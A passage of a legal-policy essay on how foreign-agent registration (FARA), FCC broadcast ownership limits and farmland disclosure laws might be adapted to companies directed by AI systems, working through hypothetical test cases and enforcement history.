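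Suppose the AIC with a citizen owner (case 3) runs a chain of bakeries, and its AI agent hires a lobbyist to oppose a tariff on flour. If "AI-directed entity" replaced "foreign principal" in the law, the lobbyist would have ten days to register, attach the contract and report the fees, and would have to tell each congressional office about the registration when sending it material for the AIC. Because the duty falls on a human who can go to prison, the law can be enforced even though software cannot be punished. This works even for the company with no human member (case 5), since the lobbyist can be held responsible even if nobody inside the company can.

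The lobbyist must know what the client is. An AIC's name reveals this, but an ordinary LLC's does not, and the lobbyist may have only exchanged emails with an "operations manager" that is software. FARA's criminal penalties require a wilful violation, so a lobbyist who honestly believed the manager was human would not face them. Congress could adopt the FEC's broader standard, which also covers a failure to ask obvious questions. Case 2 would still be difficult, because a lobbyist cannot tell from outside whether a board that always accepts the AI system's recommendations has ever considered one.

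This version also does not cover any AI-directed entity that does its own political work. FARA places duties on the agents of foreign principals, not on the principals. A foreign ministry usually needs local help, but an AIC may not, because its AI agent can write to senators and buy advertisements through an automated platform without dealing with a human.

The platform might count as the agent. Covington notes that in 2019 a federal court in Florida held that a company had to register as a "publicity agent" because it had agreed to broadcast a government-owned foreign news agency's radio programmes. By the same reasoning, a social network that sold political advertising to AICs might have to register for each of them. It would probably refuse the advertisements instead, and AI-directed companies would be shut out of much of politics without Congress having voted for it.

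The word "request" would cause more trouble here than it does with foreign principals, because an AI agent can make a great many requests. Suppose the bakery's AI agent emails 40,000 customers asking them to write to their senators about the tariff. A literal reading of the law would require every customer who writes to register, because each has acted at the principal's request to influence a federal official. The same reading would apply today if a foreign airline emailed its American passengers about landing rights, and the law is tolerable partly because nobody enforces it that way.

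Congress would also have to decide whether to copy the exemption for political work that directly furthers a company's real business. The exemption would cover the flour lobbyist, leaving the law to apply mostly to entities whose business is politics. Without it, a citizen's bakery would face a heavier burden than a foreign paper company that lobbies on tariffs.

Adding a question to an existing form would be cheaper than building a new register. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). The bill would require lobbyists to name any foreign government or party, other than the client, that helps plan, direct, supervise or control their lobbying. An AI version would require them to disclose whether an AI system does any of those things. It would cover the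 flour lobbyist, but not a public relations firm that never contacts officials.

### The AI as agent

In the opposite version, the trade ministry does without the Ohio firm and instructs an AI agent to write the posts and email congressional staff.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) already covers some political activity by AI-directed entities. Under FARA, an agent must be a "person", which includes companies and other organisations but not software, so whoever runs the software has the duty to register. If an AI-directed company runs a campaign on the orders of a foreign government ministry, the company is the agent and must register like any other company.

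American consultants have used companies as fronts in this way without AI. According to FARA.us, a site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, Barry Bennett registered a consultancy that worked for the embassy of Qatar. Bennett and an associate, Douglas Watts, also formed Yemen Watch, a company that ran a $773,000 publicity campaign against Saudi Arabia and appeared in none of the filings. In January 2024 they settled with prosecutors and agreed to pay fines of $100,000 and $25,000. An AIC could have run the same campaign with fewer people knowing about it.

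An AIC would have trouble filing because a majority of a company's officers or directors, or of the persons who perform their functions, must swear to the registration statement. In an AIC, software performs those functions, which raises the same problem as the certificate in S. 5075. FARA also makes officers and directors personally liable if their company fails to register, and they remain liable after it dissolves. An AIC may have no officers or directors, in which case its human or corporate member could dissolve it the day after a campaign ended and nobody would be liable under that provision. Congress would need to place both the duty to swear to the statement and the liability for failure to register on the member and, where the member is a company, on that company's human owner.

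The definition of political activities is another problem because it depends on what the agent "believes" or "intends". A federal version of Delaware's presumption about an AI agent's intent would help.

If the foreign owner in case 4 lives abroad and tells the Delaware company to have the AIC campaign against a tariff, the AIC is acting through an intermediary for a foreign principal and must register unless an exemption applies. Suppose instead that the AI agent takes up the campaign without an order or request from anyone. The Delaware company can still retrain the AI agent or dissolve the AIC, which looks like control, and the foreign owner finances the Delaware company. Under the wording of the statute, that could be enough if the campaign is in the owner's interests. FARA may therefore reach further here than the ban on campaign money, which does not clearly cover this situation. A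 prosecutor would still struggle, because there would be no sign that anyone had given the AIC a task. If the owner moved to Seattle, there would be no foreign principal.

One provision seems well suited to cases with hidden owners, because the government does not have to prove the specific identity of a foreign principal outside the United States. If investigators followed a chain of shell companies out of the country and could trace it no further, they could still bring a case if they could show that someone abroad was at the end of it.

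The table shows how far each version reaches. The last column applies FARA as it now stands.

| Test case | AI-directed entity as principal | AI as agent of a foreign principal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager approves advertisements that AI drafted | Does not apply, because a human decides | Applies only if a foreigner asked for the advertisements |
| 2. Board has never rejected an AI recommendation | Applies only if the board's vote is a formality | Applies only if a foreigner is behind the decisions |
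| 3. AIC with a citizen member; AI agent chooses | Applies to people and firms the AIC hires | Does not apply |
| 4. The same AIC with a hidden foreign owner | Applies to people and firms the AIC hires | Applies if the owner is abroad and directs or controls the work |
| 5. Company with no human member | Applies to people and firms the company hires | Does not apply unless an outsider gives the orders |
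| 6. AI agent with no company behind it | Does not apply | Does not apply |

In one column the entity is a principal because no human directs it, while in the other the AI is an agent because a human does. An operator who escaped the first rule by naming a human decision-maker could fall under the second if that person worked for a foreign government. A statute with both rules would be harder to evade than one with either alone, but it still would not require an AIC to register when it acts for its American owner and hires nobody.

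Case 6 falls outside the registration requirement because there is nobody to register. No company employs anyone in this case, so the entity-as-principal version has neither a principal nor an agent. Nobody told the software to spread its messages, so it is not working for a principal, and it is not a "person" who could file. Congress could redefine "principal" to include AI systems, but then a retired teacher who reposted a message at the software's prompting might have to register, while the software continued to spread messages. Registering the AI system itself, as some people propose, would at least put the duty on whoever built or released it.

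### FARA's enforcement record

Congress passed FARA after a special committee found that Nazi Germany had built an underground propaganda network out of American firms and citizens. According to FARA.us, Congress hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter such propaganda. During the Second World War, prosecutors brought 19 cases against 61 people and organisations and convicted 36 of them.

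In 1966 Congress shifted the law's emphasis from propaganda to lobbying and narrowed the definition of an agent. Prosecutions then almost stopped. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division’s Enforcement and Administration* (2016) counted seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas under FARA and two in guilty pleas to other charges. The other two were dismissed. The department had not sought a civil injunction since 1991.

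Legal News' *Justice Dept. criticized over foreign lobbying enforcement* reported the department's reply that its critics were giving prosecutions too much weight, because FARA is mainly a disclosure law. That is a fair point, but the audit also found problems with disclosure. The number of active registrants fell from 916 in 1987 to 360 in 2014. In the auditors' sample, 62% of initial registrations were late, and half of the registrants had filed at least one six-monthly update late. A unit of about eight people ran the system and had no power to demand documents from suspected unregistered agents. A register of those who work for AI-directed entities would need that power more, because the outward signs of AI direction are so faint.

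Prosecutors became much more active after the audit. Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, pleaded guilty in 2018 to a conspiracy that included violating FARA through work for Ukraine's government. FARA.us lists 12 resolved cases since 2019, including those under a related ban on public officials acting as foreign agents. Nine ended in a guilty plea or a jury conviction. In 2023 a jury convicted Fugees musician Prakazrel Michel of acting as an unregistered agent of China and of channelling foreign money into the 2012 presidential election through straw donors. He received a 14-year sentence.

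Other cases ended in acquittal, dismissal or pardon. In 2019 a jury acquitted Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, of misleading the department's FARA unit about work for Ukraine. Another jury acquitted the investor Thomas Barrack in 2022 under Section 951, a separate law on agents of foreign governments. Bijan Rafiekian, who had worked on a campaign for the extradition of a Turkish cleric, was convicted in 2019, but prosecutors dropped the case in 2023 after a long series of appeals. Trump pardoned Manafort and the fundraiser Elliott Broidy. Joe Biden pardoned Kaveh Afrasiabi as part of a prisoner exchange; prosecutors had accused Afrasiabi of working for Iran.

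The department's most important defeat concerned Steve Wynn, a casino owner. It alleged that in 2017 Wynn had lobbied Trump and administration officials, at the request of a Chinese vice minister, to remove a Chinese businessman from the United States. Wynn stopped lobbying in October 2017. The department told him to register in May 2018 and sued him in 2022. In *Attorney General of the United States v. Stephen Wynn* (2024), Judge Patricia Millett wrote for a unanimous panel that the duty to register had ended when the lobbying did, so a court could no longer enforce it. The statute provides that ceasing to be an agent "shall not relieve such agent" of the duty to file for the earlier period, but the panel had to follow the same court's contrary decision from 1987.

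For AI, the ruling matters more than any of the convictions. Wynn lobbied for about four months, and the department's letter arrived seven months after that. An AI agent could run a national campaign over a weekend and finish well before the ten-day filing deadline. Under the ruling, no court in Washington could order the company to register once the campaign had ended. Prosecutors would still have five years to bring criminal charges, but they would have to prove wilfulness, which is as hard here as in a campaign-money case. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, the Foreign Agents Transparency Act, would let the Attorney General require registration after the work has ended. Any AI version of the law would need the same rule.

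Enforcement also depends heavily on who runs the department. In a memorandum of 5 February 2025, quoted in FARA.us' *Trump Revives FARA Enforcement*, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors" and directed the FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) pointed out that espionage takes information out of the country, while influence operations put information in. Read literally, the policy might therefore rule out criminal charges for the kind of activity that FARA was written to cover.

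Prosecutors cited the memorandum when they dropped foreign-agent charges against Representative Henry Cuellar of Texas in August 2025. The case against David Rivera, a former Florida congressman, went ahead. Prosecutors said his firm had signed a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company, and that he then lobbied for better relations without registering. A Miami jury convicted Rivera on 1 May 2026.

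In September 2025 Trump directed terrorism investigators to look at non-governmental organisations and citizens with foreign ties who violate FARA by supporting groups that encourage domestic terrorism. On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly warned of the penalties for unregistered agents. The law firm Wiley wrote in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) that the warning may be a sign of more enforcement.

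The regulations are also unsettled. In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the department proposed to replace the exemption for foreign companies' business lobbying. Officials would instead weigh all the circumstances to decide whether the work mainly served a domestic or a foreign interest. Certain kinds of foreign government involvement would rule out the exemption. The proposal received 16 substantive comments and then went more than a year without further action.

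In August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the proposals, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The final rule is expected to widen the exemptions that companies and law firms use and clarify how to label digital media, but it has no publication date. The proposed test would be hard to adapt for AI. Officials can at least ask whether lifting a tariff mainly helps a foreign exporter or American shoppers, but it is much less clear how they would separate an AI agent's interests from those of the AIC it manages.

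### Vague wording and selective use

A law this broad gives officials a wide choice of targets. In 1950 the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois chaired the Peace Information Center, which circulated the Stockholm Peace Appeal, a call to ban nuclear weapons that more than 2.5 million Americans signed. The appeal had come from a committee abroad. The Justice Department saw that committee as part of a Soviet propaganda effort and told the Center to register as the committee's "publicity agent". The Center answered that it was an American organisation and took no orders from anyone. In 1951 a grand jury indicted Du Bois and four other officers, who each faced up to five years in prison.

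At the trial, prosecutors argued that the Center could be the foreign committee's agent without the committee knowing it, as long as the Center meant to spread the committee's message. The judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence as soon as the prosecution rested. But the press had already portrayed the defendants as Soviet sympathisers, and the Center had closed within months of opening, as FARA.us' *A Look Back* recounts.

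The prosecutors' theory treated people who agreed with a foreign principal as its agents, and an AI version of FARA would invite the same mistake. People who campaign for looser AI regulation, or for AI systems' rights, will often agree with an AI-directed company's positions. Some will use its research or take its grants. An official who disliked their views could ask whether they were acting at its "request", and they would find it hard to prove they weren't.

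Something similar has already happened under the existing law. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland with concerns that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, was shaping American AI policy without having registered under FARA. His concern is plausible on the statute's wording. A British institute is a foreign principal, and an American who briefs officials at its request is doing what the Act describes. The academic exemption does not help much, because Justice Department regulations deny it to anyone engaged in political activities. But Cruz opposed the kind of AI regulation that such institutes tend to favour, and many other think tanks with foreign ties hold views closer to his.

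Other governments have passed far harsher "foreign agent" laws. Russia's law of 2012 required non-governmental organisations to register if they received foreign money and took part in loosely defined political activity. Later amendments extended the label to journalists and private individuals, and since 2022 the authorities have been able to apply it to anyone they consider under foreign influence, even without foreign money. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2022 that the restrictions on organisations violated freedom of association. Russian officials have regularly cited FARA as their precedent.

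FARA's defenders can fairly reply that, unlike the Russian law, it requires some link of agency, so foreign money alone is not enough. Since 1966 the government has had to prove a closer relationship than prosecutors tried to prove against Du Bois. The department has also published 199 advisory opinions, which give people some idea of how the law applies to them. Registration doesn't ban any activity, and lobbyists for Japan and Canada register and keep working.

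Events in Georgia have weakened the argument that FARA's wording makes it safe. In 2024 Georgia's parliament passed a law that required organisations to register if more than 20% of their funding came from abroad. Critics called it a Russian law, nothing like FARA. The ruling party responded in 2025 by passing a close translation of FARA, with prison terms of up to five years. Independent groups in Georgia feared the new law at least as much as the old one, because prosecutors and courts they did not trust would apply its broad terms. How much a registration law threatens critics of the government seems to depend less on its text than on who enforces it. That is a reason to write an AI version narrowly, since its drafters cannot know who will enforce it in 20 years.

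### Registers in Britain, Australia and Canada

Three of America's allies have more recently designed registers that cover fewer principals than FARA does. These registers concentrate on foreign states and bodies close to those states, and largely leave out private foreign companies and individuals.

Australia's register opened in December 2018 and has stayed much smaller than the American one. In 2019 officials asked Tony Abbott, a former prime minister, to register because of a speech to a conservative conference with an American co-host, and he refused. Malcolm Turnbull, whose government had created the register, later complained to a parliamentary committee that it listed no organisation with links to the Chinese Communist Party's United Front, the party's main network for influence abroad. The covert networks that had prompted the law did not register, and they were harder to find than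 a politician who gave a public speech. In March 2024 the committee called for substantial reform.

Canada's parliament passed its foreign-influence registration law in June 2024, but the register had not opened by the end of 2025, so it had no filings.

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme opened on 1 July 2025 and has two tiers. One covers political influence work directed by any foreign state. The other, which applies to Russia and Iran, covers almost anything those states direct someone to do in Britain. Both tiers require "direction", which means more than a polite request or an unconditional grant. This test would suit AI better than FARA's wording. A lobbyist generally knows whether a client has given an instruction, so a law using the British test would cover the lobbyist the AIC hired to fight the flour tariff but not its 40,000 customers.

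## Limits on foreign ownership of broadcast licences

A company can buy an advertisement or hire a lobbyist without the government's permission, but it needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to run a radio or television station. Congress has limited foreign ownership of stations since the 1920s. The formal limit is a cap on shares, but the FCC's decisions now depend more on who controls a station than on who owns it. This focus on control would be a better model for AI than the share cap, because software can direct a company without owning any of it.

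### What the law allows

Section 310 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 310) bars foreign governments from holding any radio licence, and bars foreign citizens and foreign companies from holding a broadcast licence directly. Foreigners may own or vote no more than 20% of the shares in an American company that holds a licence. The limit is 25% for an American parent that controls the licence holder, unless the FCC allows more.

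The FCC cannot relax the 20% limit on foreign ownership of a company that holds a broadcast licence, but it can let foreigners own up to 100% of that company's parent. A foreign investor who wants more than 20% therefore buys into the parent. If the licence holder has no parent, its owners can form one in Delaware and make it the licence holder's owner, so the 20% limit does little except shift foreign investment from the licence holder to its parent.

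The 25% limit is also conditional. The statute, as quoted in the FCC's *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling Pursuant to Section 310(b)(4)* (2026), applies it only "if the Commission finds that the public interest will be served by the refusal" of the licence. That wording would require the FCC to justify a refusal, but the agency's regulations put the burden on the company, which must get approval before foreign ownership of its parent passes 25%.

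Congress originally limited foreign ownership partly because officials had worried during the First World War about "espionage and propaganda disseminated through foreign-owned radio stations", a phrase that senators repeated in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Letter to FCC on Paramount* (2026). The other reason for the limits was that frequencies are scarce. Two stations on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so somebody has to decide who may broadcast. In *Red Lion* (1969) the Supreme Court relied on this scarcity to let the government impose duties on broadcasters that it could not impose on newspapers.

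The scarcity of broadcast spectrum explains why broadcasters need licences, but not why foreigners in particular should be denied them. The argument for excluding foreigners rests on concern about propaganda. An AI version of the law would also need a reason to single out AI-directed entities, most likely the voter's need to know who is speaking.

### Counting indirect shares

Foreigners often hold their stakes through a chain of companies, so the FCC has rules for working out how much of a station's parent company each investor holds. Under the FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020), an investor's equity is the product of the equity percentages at each link in the chain. If a Canadian owns 30% of an American investment company that owns 40% of the parent, the Canadian's equity in the parent is 30% × 40%, or 12%.

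The FCC multiplies voting stakes in the same way, except that it treats a stake as 100% when it gives one company in the chain control of the next. If the parent's other shareholders are so scattered that the investment company's 40% gives it control, the Canadian's share of the votes becomes 30% × 100%, or 30%. That is above the 25% limit, even though the Canadian's equity is still 12%. Seattle's 1% rule doesn't adjust for how scattered the other shareholders are.

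The FCC is stricter about LLCs. Unless a foreign member is legally barred from running an LLC, the FCC treats that member as holding all the LLC's votes in the company below it, however small the member's own share. The FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies for Broadcast, Common Carrier and Aeronautical Radio* (2026) explains that these "deemed" votes measure potential influence and are not evidence of actual control. The FCC uses them to determine which investors need its specific approval, which is generally required above 5%.

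### How the cap became a case-by-case decision

Broadcasters long treated 25% as a firm ceiling, and the main exception was Fox. Rupert Murdoch, an Australian, became an American citizen in 1985 so that he could buy television stations. He held about three-quarters of the votes in the company that owned them. In 1995 the FCC decided that it had to count capital as well as votes, and found that News Corporation, then an Australian company, held more than 99% of the equity. It let Fox keep the arrangement anyway, partly because the rule had been unclear when Fox bought the stations.

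In 2013 the FCC announced that it would consider broadcasters' requests to exceed 25% one by one, and in 2016 it gave them the simpler application process that telephone companies already had. Approvals followed for steadily larger stakes:

- Pandora, a music streaming service, wanted to buy one radio station in South Dakota. Its shares traded publicly, and it could not prove that foreigners owned less than 25% of them. In 2015 the FCC allowed foreign ownership of up to 49.99%.
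- Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, received permission in January 2017 for foreigners to own up to 49%. The main foreign investor was the Mexican company Televisa.
- A month later, the FCC let an Australian couple, Richard and Sharon Burns, own 100% of a company with radio stations in Alaska, Arkansas and Texas.
- In 2020 it gave Cumulus and iHeartMedia, two of the largest American radio groups, permission for up to 100% foreign ownership.

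In the largest recent case, Paramount, which owns CBS and 28 television stations, wants to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. To help pay for the purchase, sovereign wealth funds from Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi and Qatar would take non-voting shares worth 15.1%, 12.8% and 10.6% of the equity, or 38.5% in total. The family of David Ellison, Paramount's chief executive, and the American investment firm RedBird would keep all the voting shares.

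The FCC's staff approved the plan on 17 September 2026. *FCC Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Foreign Investment* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that they let each fund raise its stake to 20% later and allowed total foreign equity of up to 100%. The staff accepted Paramount's assurance that the funds would not be able to "wield any influence, let alone control" over the stations, according to *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds in Warner Bros* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, had asked for a full commission vote. She replied that an investment of this size "secures influence over what gets said and made". The purchase is on hold until a court hears an antitrust challenge, with a trial due in March 2027.

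Gomez has the stronger argument, at least about influence. The three funds reportedly committed $24 billion and, according to the ruling, might invest more. A company that may need the same investors again has a reason not to offend them, whether or not they can vote. The staff's point about control is still sound, because the Ellisons can ignore the funds if they are willing to risk losing further investment.

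At both Fox and Paramount, foreigners supply much of the capital and Americans cast most or all of the votes. The 25% figure is now a threshold for review rather than a cap on ownership. A company that wants to exceed it must ask the FCC, which consults other agencies about national security and then decides whether the deal serves the public interest. The Burns ruling shows that even foreign control can pass this test. Such a broad standard is flexible, which helps when the applicant is a couple with some radio stations in Alaska, but it makes the result depend heavily on who is running the FCC.

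If a company's foreign ownership passes the limit through changes it could neither control nor reasonably foresee, the company can apply to the FCC for approval afterwards, and the FCC does not expect to penalise it. Since 2026 this policy has covered private companies as well as listed ones. An AI rule would need a similar provision, because a routine software update could put a company in breach without any manager intending it.

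### Reporting control by foreign adversaries

In January 2026 the FCC moved further away from relying on share counts. Its *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) requires licence holders to report whether any of six "foreign adversaries", including China and Russia, owns, controls or directs them. Broadcasters with six or more full-time employees must answer either way, while smaller ones generally have to report only if the answer is yes. The order was due to take effect on 9 June 2026, but the filing deadlines were still pending in April (Brooks, Class and colleagues, *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9*, 2026).

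The order only requires disclosure, but its definition of control is the most useful part of broadcasting law for AI. Control means the power to decide important matters for a company, "whether or not exercised", and it can come from a contract or an informal arrangement as well as from shares. The signs of control include power over:

- the budget and major spending
- important contracts
- new lines of business
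- the appointment of senior staff
- a merger or the company's dissolution.

A 10% owner counts as having control unless the licence holder shows otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. This reverses the burden of proof in a campaign-finance case, where the government has to prove that a foreigner took part in a decision.

One company asked the FCC to cover subtler kinds of influence, such as dependence on a supplier. The FCC refused, having reasoned in an earlier order that the Chinese government has some influence over every major global company, but that not every such company is a threat. AI will soon have some influence over every major company too, and not every such company will be a threat. A rule covering any licence holder that AI "influences" would apply to every newsroom that uses a chatbot.

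### Why a cap on AI ownership would fail

The most literal way for Congress to adapt the law would be to copy the share limits and replace "foreigners" with "AI-directed entities", though no bill proposes this.

If the AIC in case 3 acquired a radio licence in its own name, it would pass the ownership limit because its owner is a citizen, just as it would pass an ownership threshold for political spending. Its AI agent could then choose the news stories, hire the presenters and decide which political groups may buy airtime. If the AIC put the station in a subsidiary instead, the same AI agent would make the same decisions, but the 20% limit would forbid the arrangement because an AI-directed entity would own 100% of the licence holder.

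The company in case 5 has no owners and so no shares to count. It therefore passes both the AI limit and the existing foreign limit, which excludes foreigners but does not require a citizen to own the station. If the founder had left two companies that owned each other, the FCC would first have to establish that software directs them, and after that it would not need the ownership percentages.

The existing law handles case 4 better because the problem there is foreign ownership, which section 310 was written to address. The foreign owner holds 100% of the Delaware company above the AIC, which exceeds the 25% threshold, so the AIC could not keep a broadcast licence without the FCC's approval. The FCC would still have to discover who the owner was.

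### Making human control a condition of the licence

Congress could instead require that humans control every station, building partly on existing law. A licence holder already needs the FCC's permission to transfer control, and the FCC has traditionally judged control of a station by who decides its programming, staffing and finances. Similarly, American citizens must actually control US airlines as well as hold most of their voting shares.

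The present rule on transfers would probably not apply to AI, because it concerns transfers to a "person". The definition in the foreign-adversary order would also need to change. It includes the words "whether or not exercised" to catch controllers who hide their power. In case 3, those words could let the citizen claim to control the station without ever listening to it, because the citizen can retrain the AI agent or dissolve the AIC at any time. An AI rule would have to require humans to use their power.

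The following conditions, adapted from the FCC's tests, would do that. A licence holder would have to:

1. name one or more American citizens who have the final say over programming policy, senior appointments and the budget;
2. show that software cannot dismiss or overrule them;
3. keep records of the main decisions they made, including how the station handles news and political advertising;
4. get the FCC's approval before handing any of these powers to an AI system.

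Routine automation would remain legal. Many music stations let software choose the songs overnight, and self-government doesn't depend on a human choosing them. The company in case 1 would pass easily if it owned a station, because a human manager approves what the software drafts.

Case 2 would need an investigation. The FCC already has a similar problem with non-commercial stations, which often have no shareholders. It counts board seats instead of shares, so each member of a five-person board normally holds 20% of the votes. It also recognises that a board might cede its decisions to an executive, and it reviews such stations individually. If a board had always accepted an AI system's programming plan, the FCC would likewise have to find out whether the board had ceded its decisions. Counting seats would not show this, but before renewing the licence the FCC could ask the directors to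 explain a few of their decisions.

The citizen in case 3 could keep the station by taking over the main decisions, or by appointing a human manager who answered to the citizen rather than the AI agent. The company in case 5 could also hire a manager, but that manager would answer to the software, so the company would have to sell the licence unless it acquired a human owner or an independent board.

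### The licence as a lever

A licence makes a condition like this much easier to enforce than a rule on political spending. The FEC took years to fine American Pacific, and the fine was less than half of what the company had donated. A broadcaster that lied about who ran its station could lose the station, which may be worth many millions of dollars. The FCC can demand information when a company applies for a licence, renews it every eight years or wants to sell the station, so it does not have to wait for a newspaper to discover a violation.

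Officials can also use this power to get concessions they could not openly demand. In July 2025 the FCC approved an $8 billion merger between Paramount and Skydance, Ellison's company. Skydance had promised in writing that its programming would include viewpoints from across the political spectrum. In a statement carried in TV Technology's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger*, Brendan Carr, the FCC's Republican chairman, welcomed the promise as a way to correct bias at CBS. The company also agreed to keep an ombudsman for two years to review complaints about CBS News, according to a critical statement in Public Knowledge's *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger*. The government could hardly have required a newspaper to do the same.

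A condition about AI control would create new opportunities for this kind of bargaining. Nearly every station will use AI in its newsroom, and whether humans have kept enough control will often be debatable. An FCC chairman who disliked a station's coverage could pressure its owners by opening an inquiry into its software. Congress could reduce this danger by listing the decisions humans must make, as above, and by forbidding the FCC to consider what the station broadcast. This would be much better than a general duty to keep AI use "in the public interest".

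### Airtime and the internet

An AI-directed entity that wants to influence an election has little reason to buy a station when it can lease airtime on someone else's. The FCC found in 2024 that foreign governments reached American audiences without adequate disclosure mainly by leasing airtime. Its rules require stations to find out whether a lessee is a foreign government body and, if so, to disclose that on air. A federal appeals court rejected the broadcasters' challenge to these rules in 2025. The January 2026 order also requires stations to send the FCC the details of any lessee that is a foreign adversary.

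The same questions would work reasonably well for AI. A station could ask whether a human chose to lease the time, then broadcast the answer with the programme. This would cover the AICs in cases 3 and 4 and the ownerless company in case 5, none of which needs a licence to be heard. It would depend on honest answers, but the station at least has to deal with the customer and could lose its own licence.

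Most of the AI messages that worry people will not be broadcast. Publishing online requires no frequency, and in 1997 the Supreme Court refused to extend broadcasting's special treatment to the internet. Pandora, for example, needed the FCC's approval to own a single station in South Dakota, but streamed music to nearly 80 million listeners without an FCC licence. The FCC could review the Gulf funds' investment because Paramount owns broadcast stations. Neither CNN nor Paramount's streaming service would have given it that power. To address foreign control of TikTok in 2024, Congress had to pass a separate law to force its sale.

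The AI agent in case 6 needs neither a station nor a lease, so no condition on a licence would affect it. Delaware could not easily use an AIC's charter as a substitute for a broadcast licence. It could try to make the charter and the liability shield it grants depend on human control of political spending. But charters are not scarce, and *Citizens United* rejected the idea that a state may require a company to give up political speech in return for the advantages of incorporation. A control condition on broadcasters would be worth having if AI-directed companies began to buy local stations, which many people still rely on for news and emergency alerts, though it would cover a small and shrinking part of political communication.

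## Limits on foreign ownership of land

States have restricted foreign ownership of land for longer than Congress has restricted foreign ownership of radio stations. Congress worried about the audience a station gives its owner, while legislators who restrict land ownership fear the power that comes with property. A foreign landowner might gain control over part of the food supply, dominate a rural county's economy or watch a nearby military base.

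If an AI-directed company owned a third of a county's farmland, the county's politicians would have good reason to keep it happy, even if it never bought an advertisement. A limit on land ownership would act earlier than a limit on political spending because it restricts what a company can accumulate. Courts would probably also scrutinize it less strictly, since buying land is not speech and judges usually uphold an economic rule that has any rational basis.

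But a company run by software could keep its profits in shares or cryptocurrency instead of land. The land laws are more useful as a record of how limits on ownership work in practice. Land can't be hidden or moved abroad, yet owners have gotten around these laws for more than a century.

### Disclosure under the 1978 Act

Congress has never banned foreigners in general from buying private farmland. The Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act of 1978 (AFIDA) only requires foreign owners to tell the Department of Agriculture (USDA) within 90 days when they acquire or give up an interest in agricultural land, which includes forest. Citizens and permanent residents do not have to file, but an American company does if enough of it is in foreign hands. Pittman, in *Foreign Ownership of Ag Land*, a survey for the National Agricultural Law Center, sets out the current thresholds. A company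 must file if:

- one foreign person or government holds 10% or more of it;
- several foreigners acting in concert hold 10% or more between them; or
- foreigners hold 50% or more in total, whether or not they have anything to do with each other.

The last threshold is ten times Seattle's 5% limit for unconnected foreign investors, even though filing a form is a much lighter burden than losing the right to spend on elections.

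The maximum penalty is 25% of the market value of the foreign interest, so the foreign owner of a $10 million ranch could owe $2.5 million for failing to report it. USDA rarely catches owners who don't report, because it relies on them to report themselves. It imposed a record $1.2 million in penalties in 2024, but only $13,374 of that was for not filing at all, according to PNW Ag Network's *Foreign Ownership of U.S. Ag Land Continues to Increase*. Owners who filed late paid nearly all the rest, so the penalties do little to deter those who never file.

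Foreigners held an interest in just over 46 million acres, or 3.6%, of privately held agricultural land at the end of 2024, according to the USDA report *Foreign Holdings of U.S. Agricultural Land Through December 31, 2024* (Estep, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). Nearly half of the foreign-held land was forest. Canadians held about a third of the total. Chinese owners, the target of most recent state laws, held 247,659 acres, about 0.5% of the total.

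GAO's *Foreign Investments in U.S. Agricultural Land* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that USDA did not reliably collect, track or share data on foreign holdings. In its figures for 2021, USDA had counted the largest holding linked to China twice. Defence officials, who wanted to know about purchases near their bases, told the auditors that they needed more specific information sooner. USDA moved filing online in January 2026, which should reduce clerical errors but does not help it find owners who fail to file.

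On 25 June, USDA (2026) proposed a rule that would lower the 50% threshold to 10% and require a report on any foreign "beneficial owner", however small their share. USDA gives that term its own definition: a foreign person who has decision-making authority over the land, or over the company that holds it, "through any contract, understanding, relationship, or other arrangement". The power to direct a sale or a lease would count. The rule would therefore add a control test to the ownership thresholds.

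USDA's proposed rule would make the penalties harsher. According to the law firm Wiley's *New USDA Proposed Rule to Hit Foreign Ownership and Broaden Reporting Requirements* (2026), the fine for a late filing would start at $250 and grow each week by 1.5% of the interest's value, or by 2.5% for owners tied to a foreign adversary. An ordinary owner would reach the 25% cap in about 17 weeks, and an owner tied to an adversary would reach it in ten. USDA could no longer reduce a penalty for good behaviour. USDA has since reopened the proposal for public comment.

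### State bans

States have restricted foreign ownership of land much more than Congress has. At least 29 have some restriction, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law*, and most of the recent laws single out China and a few other countries.

Florida's 2023 law, SB 264, bars people domiciled in China from buying almost any property in the state unless they are US citizens or permanent residents. A person's domicile is the place where they live and mean to stay. Someone with asylum or a work or student visa may buy one home on up to two acres if it is more than five miles from a military installation. People domiciled in China must also register property they already own, and every buyer in Florida, American or not, must sign an affidavit that the purchase complies with the law. Violating the law is a crime.

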